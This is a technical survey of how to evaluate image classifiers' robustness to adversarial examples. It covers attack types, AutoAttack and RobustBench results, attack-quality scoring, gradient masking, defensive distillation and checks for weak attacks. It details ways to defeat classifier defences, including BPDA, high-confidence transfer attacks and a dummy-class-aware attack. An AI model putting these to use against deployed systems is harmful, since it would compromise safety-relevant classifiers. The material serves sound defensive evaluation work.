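A minimum-distance attack gives the whole curve in one run per image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends sorting the adversarial examples by distance and moving a threshold along the list. A fixed-budget attack takes more work because the tester must rerun it for every budget on the axis. A binary search for each image needs less computation. For image 4 of model A, a perfect attack would succeed at a budget of 1, fail at 0.5 and 0.75, and succeed at 0.875, so the search would close in on 0.8 after a few more runs.

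The left end of the curve is the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The curve can only fall or stay level from there, because a larger budget still permits every smaller change. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the axis until the attack succeeds on every image. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5 and pixels between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so a curve that is still high at that budget indicates a broken attack.

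A classifier's accuracy on unaltered images is a poor predictor of how steeply its accuracy will fall as the permitted change grows. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate on unaltered images becomes less accurate than the other as the attacks get stronger.

### Do the two kinds of attack give different curves?

Biggio and Roli prefer maximum-confidence attacks to minimum-distance attacks for security testing. But if a classifier must always name a class, perfect attacks of either kind produce the same curve of accuracy against permitted change.

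Suppose an image has an input margin of $m$, the budget is $\varepsilon$, and a tie between two classes counts as an error. If $m \le \varepsilon$, some altered image within the budget makes a wrong class match or beat the right one. The largest lead a wrong class can reach within the budget is then at least zero, so a perfect maximum-confidence attack also produces an error. If $m > \varepsilon$, no such image exists, and even a perfect maximum-confidence attack leaves the right class ahead. The two attacks therefore agree on every image at every budget.

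In the earlier two-pixel example, with the boundary 0.5 away and a budget of 1, both attacks cause one error. PGD gives the wrong class a larger lead, but this doesn't affect the curve because robust accuracy doesn't measure confidence.

The worst-case guarantee that Biggio and Roli claim for maximum-confidence attacks therefore applies to perfect minimum-distance attacks too.

The extra lead matters when a narrow error isn't enough for the attacker, as when the classifier can reject doubtful images. Suppose the two-pixel classifier answers only when its top class leads by at least 0.6. It then gives no answer at the boundary, and it gives a wrong answer only once the attacker has moved the image by 0.8. A tester who stopped at the first change of label would report an error at 0.5, where the classifier gives the user no answer.

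Even here, a minimum-distance attack can find the right answer if the tester changes the definition of success. With the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to 0.6, the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a lead of 0.6, and that change is 0.8. So the disagreement is largely about what counts as a successful attack.

Choosing $\kappa$ is harder when the image must fool a model that the attacker can't inspect, or when compression, printing or a camera will alter it before the classifier receives it, because nobody knows in advance how large a lead the image will need. Using the whole budget to get the largest possible lead is then sensible, although a large lead on one model doesn't guarantee success on another. Biggio and Roli's argument is good for these cases but not for an ordinary accuracy curve, where the practical question is which attack comes closest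 to being perfect.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Testers usually run several attacks and keep the worst result for each image. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of their Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy as its loss and the other using the difference-of-logits ratio. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-distance attack, so AutoAttack, the most widely used robustness test, already includes both fixed-limit and minimum-distance attacks. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack, so it needs only the model's scores and no gradients.

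AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence and drops an image as soon as one succeeds, so testing a fragile model takes a small fraction of the computation needed for a robust one. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for the public leaderboard described in their 2020 paper *RobustBench*. They worried that designers would tune new defences to resist AutoAttack's four attacks, so they also invite results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of one defence. They especially invite these results when AutoAttack flags a robustness estimate as possibly too high.

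The leaderboard on the RobustBench site gives each model's accuracy on unaltered images and its robust accuracy at one fixed budget. That makes two points on a curve. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected all 186 robust models from its four main rankings:

| Images and budget | Models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
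| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 leads the largest ranking, with 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. AutoAttack can therefore fool it on about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Neither CIFAR-10 ranking in Bunzel's collection contains a model published after 2024, so the record is not very recent.

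Nearly all of this robustness comes from adversarial training, in which designers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Bunzel mainly examines how much this reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels 99.5% of these correctly, 5.9 points more than the MeanSparse network. That comparison is a little unfair to MeanSparse, because the two networks have different designs. The average loss for the robust models in that ranking was 12.0 points when Bunzel compared them all with the best ordinary classifier, but 7.6 points when he compared each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

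The accuracy curves of ordinary and robust classifiers commonly cross in practice. The ordinary classifier is more accurate with no change to the images, but a modest budget often reduces its accuracy to the level of guessing, so the robust one overtakes it somewhere between zero and the leaderboard's budget. Someone choosing between them would want to know where, which can't be determined from accuracy at those two budgets alone.

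### Scoring the attacks themselves

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues used robustness curves to compare attacks instead of models. For each image, they took the smallest successful change that any attack in their collection found. They used these minima to draw the lowest curve the collection could produce, then scored each attack by how close its own curve came to it.

The score uses the area under the curve. This area is simply the average smallest change, because each image adds a strip as long as its own distance. If $S_a$ is the area for one attack, $S_{\text{best}}$ the area for the whole collection, and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the collection has defeated every image, then

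$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - S_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - S_{\text{best}}}$$

where $\rho(0)$ is ordinary accuracy. An attack that always matches the collection's best result scores 1, and one that finds nothing up to $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0.

For model A, suppose a weaker attack finds changes of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5. Its area is 0.66, against a best area of 0.60, so its optimality is (1.5 − 0.66)/(1.5 − 0.60), or 93%. Now suppose the fifth image had needed a change of 15 instead of 1.5, and the attack had found that change too. Its results on the other images would be the same, but its score would rise to 99.5%. Cinà and colleagues intended to penalise attacks less on models that are harder to fool, but as a side effect, a single image that needs a very large change can give a mediocre attack an almost perfect score.

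They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, allowing each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image. A pass is one calculation of either the scores or the gradient, so this is enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. They turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-distance attacks by searching for the smallest budget at which each one succeeded. The highest scores on CIFAR-10 were:

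| Distance | Best attack | Original purpose | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | Minimum distance | 98.4% |
| L1 | PDPGD | Minimum distance | 93.2% |
| L2 | DDN | Minimum distance | 92.9% |
| L-infinity | Targeted Auto-PGD | Fixed budget | 97.6% |

Untargeted Auto-PGD tied with DDN for L2, so both kinds of attack can do well on the same task, as the equivalence argument suggests.

The differences between implementations of the same attack were much larger. On CIFAR-10 with L1 distance, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in one popular software library scored about 26%. The library used five random starts by default instead of one, and used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original code did badly, scoring 36.2% for L2 and 39.1% for L-infinity, against 95.9% and 97.0% for another library's version. The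 original used cross-entropy by default, while the better version used the difference-of-logits ratio. A description of an Auto-PGD test is therefore inadequate unless it names the code, the loss and the number of restarts.

The limit on passes also affects the results, because Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the Carlini-Wagner attack's long search for $c$ to stay within it. The attack's low scores therefore partly reflect its slowness.

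An attack can also rank differently at different budgets. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared two iterative attacks on CIFAR-10, one of which used momentum from earlier steps. The attack with momentum did better at smaller L2 distances, but the other did better near a success rate of 100%. Two research groups could therefore take correct measurements at different budgets and disagree about which attack was stronger. Wu and colleagues proposed comparing the areas under the curves over a stated range, which resolves the disagreement only if everyone uses the same range.

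### Building a test from a pool of attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extended the AttackBench approach to a full test for defences. Four of them (Biggio, Demontis, Fumera and Roli) had also worked on the iCub study, which was led by a different Melis. The iCub study used maximum-confidence attacks, but the new paper builds its accuracy curves entirely from minimum-distance attacks, which Biggio and Roli had once described as less suitable for security assessment. This is hardly a retraction of their earlier view, since the new paper deals with classifiers that always give an answer.

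The *attack frontier* is the lowest accuracy curve that a pool of attacks can produce. For each image, it uses the smallest adversarial change that any attack in the pool has found. The frontier is an estimate, because an attack outside the pool might find a smaller one.

Their pool contained seven methods, though not every method works for every distance. One was a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks an image's budget after finding an error and otherwise expands it, so it doesn't need a separate run at each budget. They also tried random restarts and attacks aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. An attack aimed at one class still counted as successful if the classifier chose a different wrong class.

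Running everything would be expensive. Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller set of attacks, or ensemble, that came close to the frontier at a limited cost. They measured cost in queries, which are the same as AttackBench's passes, and used a greedy method:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider every permitted increase, such as giving one attack another 200 queries.
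3. Choose the increase that improves the ensemble's average optimality most per added query.
4. Repeat until the total reaches the limit or nothing helps.

They recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble includes the smaller one, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue later, keeping the earlier results. Some attacks were useful with few queries. In the 12,000-query ensemble for L1, for example, one method used only 100 queries for its main run.

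The experiments covered 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles from 17 models and kept the other 13 as held-out defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Average optimality differed between the two groups by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is encouraging, but nine of the 13 held-out models came from the same paper or code collection as one of the 17, so a defence built on a new principle would be a harder test.

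### Did the new ensembles beat AutoAttack?

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack in two ways. One was the *attack optimality index*, which is the AttackBench score under a new name. The other was robust accuracy at the usual budget for each distance, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out defences the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack:

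| Measure and queries | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality, 4,000 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Optimality, 8,000 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Optimality, 12,000 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Robust accuracy, 4,000 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Robust accuracy, 8,000 | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy, 12,000 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest for L2, where the ensembles lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did at 12,000 queries. One ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack but 15.5% under the ensembles, so AutoAttack had overstated its robustness. The average improvement for L1 was 0.6 points.

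For L-infinity, the distance used in three of RobustBench's four main rankings, AutoAttack still did better on eight of the 13 models at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The average difference was only 0.2 points, but AutoAttack never needed more than 6,691 queries per image on these models, while the ensemble was allowed 12,000. Someone who only wants the robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore has little reason to switch. However, the ensemble's 12,000 queries produce the entire curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, whereas AutoAttack would have to run again at each budget.

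The optimality figures for AutoAttack are also less direct, because AutoAttack gives no minimum distances. Scionis and colleagues instead ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve is below one of these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The comparison at the usual budget doesn't have this problem.

AutoAttack has no L0 version to compare with. For L0, the 12,000-query ensembles scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models. These scores measure how close the ensembles came to the best results from the same pool of attacks, so they can't show how many smaller changes the whole pool missed.

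### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

A defence's place on a leaderboard can depend on the budget chosen. Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences using AutoAttack at ten budgets. With L2 distance on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places across these budgets. With L-infinity distance on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places.

These changes are large, but rankings don't always collapse when the attacker gets a bigger budget than usual. For L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of defences whose curves crossed beyond the usual budget. One crossing can't explain the movement of ten models, so most of that movement must have happened at smaller budgets, where ordinary accuracy still strongly influences the order. Some models are also almost tied. Two of the CIFAR-10 defences differed by 0.1 points at 8/255, which is one image in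 1,000.

To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues proposed a *defence optimality index*. For each image, they measured how large a change each model needed before it made an error, and kept the largest value. These values give the *defence frontier*, the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

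The four CIFAR-10 models that came first for one of the distances had these scores, in percent:

| Distance used in the model's training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| L2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| L-infinity | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |

Each winner had been trained against the distance on which it won. The L-infinity winner ranked in the bottom half for every other distance, and the L0 winner ranked close to last for every distance except L0. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where the same five models took the top five places for L0, L1 and L2, and three of them were near the top for every distance. RobustBench's attack rankings cover only L-infinity and L2, so users can't tell from them whether a model is weak against changes to a few pixels.

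The index is less independent of the budget than it sounds. Since the area under a curve equals the average smallest change, the index is one average divided by another. For models A and B at the start of this section, the frontier distances are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5, which average 0.82. A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.78. If A's fifth image needed a change of 2 instead of 1.5, A would score 0.76 and B 0.70, reversing their order. Accuracy would be unchanged at every budget below 1.5, with B still getting every image wrong from 0.7 onwards and A still getting most wrong from 0.3.

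An average over all budgets also gives weight to changes so large that the tester may not care about them. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area can't show whether a model is strong against small changes or large ones, and advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use. Following that advice seems better than relying on the index. A tester who knows roughly what an attacker can do should compare the curves over that range and report any point where they cross.

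Ensembles that use fewer queries can sometimes settle such a comparison early. Scionis and colleagues describe an established defence measured with 12,000 queries and a new candidate measured with 4,000. If the candidate's curve is already lower everywhere, further queries can only lower it more, so the tester can drop the candidate. They conclude that the candidate is less robust at every budget. This is slightly too strong, because the established defence's curve is also an upper estimate, and a better attack might lower it below the candidate's.

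That risk is greatest for defences that disrupt gradients, on purpose or by accident. Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their test does not evaluate these defences faithfully. AutoAttack has an advantage on such models at any number of queries, because its Square Attack doesn't use gradients.

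## Checking that the attack was strong enough

When an attack fails to find an adversarial example, either none exists within the perturbation budget or the search missed one. The measured robust accuracy is the same either way, so a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. The best-known case is a defence called defensive distillation.

### How distillation stopped the older attacks

Distillation trains a second network to imitate a first one. In defensive distillation the two have the same design, and during training softmax divides every score by a constant $T$, the temperature:

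$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The designer trains the first network at a high temperature $T$, records its probabilities for every training image, and trains the second network to reproduce them at the same temperature. After training, the designer sets $T$ back to 1.

A high temperature pushes the network towards large scores. With two classes, a probability of 99% requires a lead of 4.6 at $T = 1$ but 460 at $T = 100$. When the temperature returns to 1, a lead of 460 leaves the other class with a probability of about $10^{-200}$. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and usually the gradient too. When Carlini and Wagner distilled a network at a temperature of 100, the absolute values of its scores for each image added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

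This looked like robustness to someone running the older attacks. In the original tests on MNIST digits, the attack succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks use the scores, so the rounding doesn't affect them. They succeeded on every image, whether the change was measured by L0, L2 or L-infinity. Across MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, the average L2 change needed to fool the network had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05).

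"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" concludes that distillation added almost no value, which slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10. With random targets, distillation raised the average L2 change needed to fool the network from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, an increase of about 80%. But the distilled network was still very easy to fool, since a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each by less than 3 on a 0–255 scale.

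Some older attacks failed even with access to the scores. One method, which alters a few pixels at a time, failed because it gives a change in a very unlikely class's score as much weight as a change in the leading class's score, and distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes. The single-step sign attack still failed after the attacker divided the scores by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

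### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, adversarial examples exist but the attacker can't find them by following the gradient. Vanishing gradients can cause this, as can a processing step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker can get round such a step with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step when computing the prediction but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. Some defences make random choices for each image, so the gradient changes from one calculation to the next. Averaging the gradient over many random choices usually restores a useful direction.

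Gradient masking can also appear in a model with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers of ballot images. Two ordinary networks gave one class a probability that rounded to exactly 1, which reduced their gradients to zero. A modified difference-of-logits ratio avoided this problem.

A crude test of whether an attack is using the gradient is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. The model looked about as robust under the noise as under the supposed gradient, so the gradient contributed very little to the attack. The same study attributes part of another compression method's robustness to the realism of its reconstructions, because making them more realistic improved robustness without worsening gradient masking.

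### Four checks, tried on distillation

**A working attack must drive accuracy to zero at large budgets.** If accuracy levels off above zero or rises as the budget grows, that is a sign the attack is broken. On one of the ballot classifiers, for example, Auto-PGD sometimes did worse with a larger budget.

This check would have shown that the attack behind the distillation result was too weak. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original kind of evaluation on a distilled digit classifier and measured 95% robust accuracy. When they removed the limit on the change, the attack still failed on all ten images they tried. Their normal limit for digits was 0.5. If that is an L-infinity limit, an attacker could turn every digit the same plain grey, so the true robust accuracy could not have been 95%.

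**If an attack is strong enough, adding steps or restarts should not change the result.** Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some models have needed a million. Using at least ten random starting points is reasonable. Pintor and colleagues re-tested an ensemble defence that had 48% robust accuracy after 10 steps of PGD and 0% after 100.

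A distilled network would easily pass this check. If the gradient is exactly zero, the attack never changes the image, so a million steps give the same result as ten. A stable result is meaningful only after the tester has confirmed that the attack makes progress.

**The result must hold under a different loss.** On the distilled digit classifier, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 99% robust accuracy, and the same attack with the difference-of-logits ratio left 0%. Cross-entropy can also be the stronger choice. On a defence that also rejects suspicious images, Pintor and colleagues measured 3% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 68% with the ratio. When two losses give different results, the tester should find out why one of them failed.

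A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a gradient-free attack or random noise finds errors that the gradient attack missed, something is wrong with the gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because two attacks can have the same average success rate while failing on different images.

**High-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended model must not fool the defended one.** Carlini and Wagner propose this check for any new defence. The tester makes the examples on an ordinary model, where the gradients work, and then tests the defended model on them, so the check can be used even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

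The requirement is too strict if taken literally. A model with a robust accuracy of 60% still makes errors within the budget, and some of them will appear in a transfer test. A better criterion, from the later guide by Carlini and colleagues, is that the transfer attack should succeed less often than the direct attack.

### Breaking distillation a second time

To see how much confidence matters for transfer, Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary networks of the same design, each on half of the MNIST training images. They made adversarial examples on one network, with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set between 0 and 40, and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly from $\kappa = 0$ to $\kappa = 20$, then levelled off near 100%.

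"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" then repeated the experiment with a distilled second network, trained at a temperature of 100. The examples transferred again, but the transfer rate reached 100% only when the confidence parameter was $\kappa = 40$. An attacker could therefore defeat distillation without computing a gradient on the distilled network.

Attacking the distilled network probably took twice the $\kappa$ because its decision boundary differs more from that of the first, ordinary network. The distilled network's large scores don't explain the increase, since $\kappa$ measures the lead in the first network's scores.

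Two small classifiers show why a larger lead helps. Take the earlier toy model, where A scores $1 - x_1$ and B scores $x_1$, and suppose that a second model gives B the same score but gives A a score of $1.3 - x_1$. At every image, B's lead on the second model is 0.3 lower than on the first:

| $\kappa$ on the first model | $x_1$ | B's lead on the first model | B's lead on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
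| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The attack transfers once $\kappa$ is larger than 0.3, the size of the disagreement between the models. Real models disagree by different amounts on different images, so more examples transfer as $\kappa$ increases. This fits the steady rise that Carlini and Wagner measured.

But the disagreement can also grow as the attacker changes the image. Suppose a third model gives A a score of $1 - x_2$ and B a score of $x_2$. The attacker changes only the first pixel, which this model ignores, so A stays ahead by 1 whatever $\kappa$ is.

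The MNIST experiment also set no limit on the size of the change, and a higher $\kappa$ requires a larger change. A transfer rate of 100% at $\kappa = 40$ therefore doesn't measure the distilled network's robust accuracy at any particular limit. Someone checking a claim about robustness to changes of up to 8/255 should use a maximum-confidence attack that stays within that limit.

### What else transfer depends on

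Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what else matters besides confidence. If the attacker makes an L2 change of size $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss is close to a straight line over that distance, then

$$\text{rise in the target's loss} \approx \varepsilon \cdot \cos\theta \cdot \|g\|$$

where $g$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the surrogate and the target. Transfer is therefore easier when the target is sensitive to its input (a long gradient) and when the two gradients point the same way (a cosine near 1).

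If the loss is B's lead over A, the formula is exact for the toy models. The first two models have the same gradient, of length 2, so the cosine is 1 and a change of 0.7 raises B's lead on the second model by 0.7 × 1 × 2 = 1.4, from −1.3 to 0.1. The third model's gradient is at right angles to the first's, so the cosine is zero and the attack doesn't change B's lead on that model.

The third influence that Demontis and colleagues identify is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker trained the surrogate on a different sample of the same data. An unstable surrogate's loss has its own dips and peaks, and an attack can get stuck in one that the target's loss doesn't have.

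They tested these ideas on the digits 8 and 9, with separate sets of 5,900 images for the surrogate and the target. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates produced attacks that transferred better, for all five kinds of classifier compared. (Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.) Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well. A second experiment, on Android malware, gave similar results. The neural networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons for the digits, so the advice to use a simple surrogate may not carry over to large image models.

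Demontis and colleagues also recommend maximum-confidence attacks for transfer, but they take this recommendation from earlier work and use no other kind of attack. Their results support the formula but provide little evidence about confidence itself.

The cosine is quick to compute because it needs no attack, but it does need the target's gradient, which a tester has and a black-box attacker doesn't. It is also unreliable in the cases where a tester suspects masking. On a distilled network, the cross-entropy gradient is nearly always zero, so the formula would predict no transfer, yet Carlini and Wagner's examples transferred. Using scores for the loss, as Demontis and colleagues do, avoids this problem. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds that the measure can't handle JPEG compression, which has no gradient, and becomes unstable when a defence makes random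 choices. The cosine also counts every pixel, although robust classifiers have gradients close to zero at many of them.

Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model, typically the same network without its defence, and also trying a network with strong adversarial training. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 71 defended CIFAR-10 models and 21 defended ImageNet models by robust accuracy, then used the worst, the median and the best of each group as surrogates. The surrogate's robustness made little difference, so the tester does not need to search for the most robust one available.

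A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, as a defence based on JPEG compression shows. Its designers generated adversarial examples against the network without the compression step, then tested them on the complete system. When Pintor and colleagues repeated that test, robust accuracy was 74%. It fell to 1% when they attacked the complete system directly, using BPDA to get past the compression.

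Pintor and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the original attack, a minimum-distance method that produces low-confidence errors, but that can't be the whole explanation. They also transferred examples made with Auto-PGD, which doesn't stop at the decision boundary, and accuracy was still 51% with one loss and 70% with the other. Their successful attack used both more confident examples and gradients from the complete defence, and the gradients probably mattered more.

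### Signs of failure during the attack

The JPEG defence was one of seven with flawed or doubtful evaluations that Pintor and colleagues used to develop six warning signs. Software can check for all six while an attack runs:

| Sign | How to detect it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation returns an error | Use scores, or BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average the loss over random variations |
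| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial image but returned a later image that isn't one | Keep the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the simplified model but not the complete defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Unlimited attack fails | The search finds no error even with no budget | Change the loss |

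Silent success is a programming mistake that affected the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries at the time. Anyone measuring confidence should check for a similar mistake, because the last image in a search may be adversarial but have a smaller lead than an earlier one.

The signs were most useful when several problems occurred together. One defence used an unusual activation function that made the loss extremely jagged. An evaluation similar to the published one measured 67% accuracy under attack, and Auto-PGD lowered this to 35% with one loss and 28% with the other. The signs pointed to an unstable loss, an unfinished search and silent successes, and correcting all three lowered accuracy to 9%. Some signs remained, so the true accuracy may be lower.

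Pintor and colleagues also examined six models with respected robustness results, five of them from RobustBench. On each model, an unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still find most of the errors nearby. They also did not produce a stronger attack that lowered any of the six robustness figures.

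### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks look for symptoms of a weak attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly, by giving it a model that certainly has an adversarial example within the budget. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
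2. Generate random altered images well inside the budget, and others exactly at its limit.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups, giving the original image the same label as the inner group. Skip the image if the separation isn't perfect.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class model.

Every image altered by the maximum allowed amount now has a different label from the original, so each one is an adversarial example. An attack that can't find any of them can't be used to show that the real defence is robust. Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of the images.

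The test also rescales the new layer so that its scores have about the same range as the original network's. Without this step, the new layer could shrink the large scores that made the attack fail on a model like the distilled one, and the test could then miss that failure.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. The failures led Zimmermann's team to examine the other two and break them as well. One had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found a planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left the network's batch normalisation layers in training mode, so the model kept changing during the attack. After the team fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed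 the test with a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted class rather than from the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because the new two-class model makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. The tester should therefore always run a random search with about as many tries as the attack uses.

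The test can also be too hard, because the tester decides how close the new boundary is to the planted examples. Four of the improved attacks failed it even though they had greatly reduced the measured robustness of the real defences. If an attack fails the test, a *high* robust accuracy measured with it therefore isn't trustworthy, but a low one still is, because the adversarial images prove it.

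### How often published defences still fail

Nobody has a reliable failure rate for defences against adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over fifty from leading venues. Neither paper reports how many defences people tried and failed to break. The 11 out of 13 in the planted-example study isn't a reliable failure rate either, because most of those defences had attracted attention because they were broken.

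Most defences may never be tested a second time. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 varied defence papers with public code, but got the code to run for only 46. The usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions. These failures don't show whether the other defences work, but an outsider would struggle to find out.

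A case from 2026 shows that the problem has outlived the standard tests. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examined a defence called DUCAT, which adds extra "dummy" classes to a network with adversarial training. The dummy classes act as a safe place for attacked images to land, so an attack that only drives an image out of its correct class can end up there without doing any harm. The new attack takes the dummy classes into account. All the results below are robust accuracies at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

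| Training method combined with DUCAT | AutoAttack | New attack, 100 steps | New attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 50.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |
| PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 25.2% | 16.6% | 10.6% |

AutoAttack used about 4,900 steps and still overstated the robustness of every model by at least 10 percentage points. Its mix of attacks performs some of the checks above automatically, but that didn't help because the attacks optimized the wrong objective.

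Attacks are most likely to be too weak when the defence is unusual. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues considered adversarial training and its variants the only empirical defences that had survived years of attacks. Another defence, diffusion purification, uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that some later tests of this defence computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly. The review also describes gradient masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under certain training settings, so even a model trained by an established method needs these checks.

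## What the tests reveal about decision margins

A strong attack estimates how far an image lies from the decision boundary, but it can take thousands of passes through the network. Computing the score margin takes only one pass. A tester can use the margin to estimate this distance, but only with some knowledge of how steeply the scores change around the image.

### From score margin to distance

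Let $M(x)$ be the predicted class's lead over its closest rival, and let $g$ be the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixels. For a small change $\delta$,

$$M(x + \delta) \approx M(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

Among all changes of L2 length $d$, the one that points directly against the gradient lowers the lead most, by about $d\,\|g\|$. The lead therefore reaches zero at a distance of about

$$d \approx \frac{M(x)}{\|g\|}$$

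The input margin is roughly the score margin divided by the size of its gradient. If two images both have a score margin of 4 but gradient sizes of 2 and 40, the first is about 2 from the decision boundary and the second about 0.1.

The formula is exact for the toy classifier with two pixels, where a lead of 1 divided by a gradient of length 2 gives 0.5. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the estimate.

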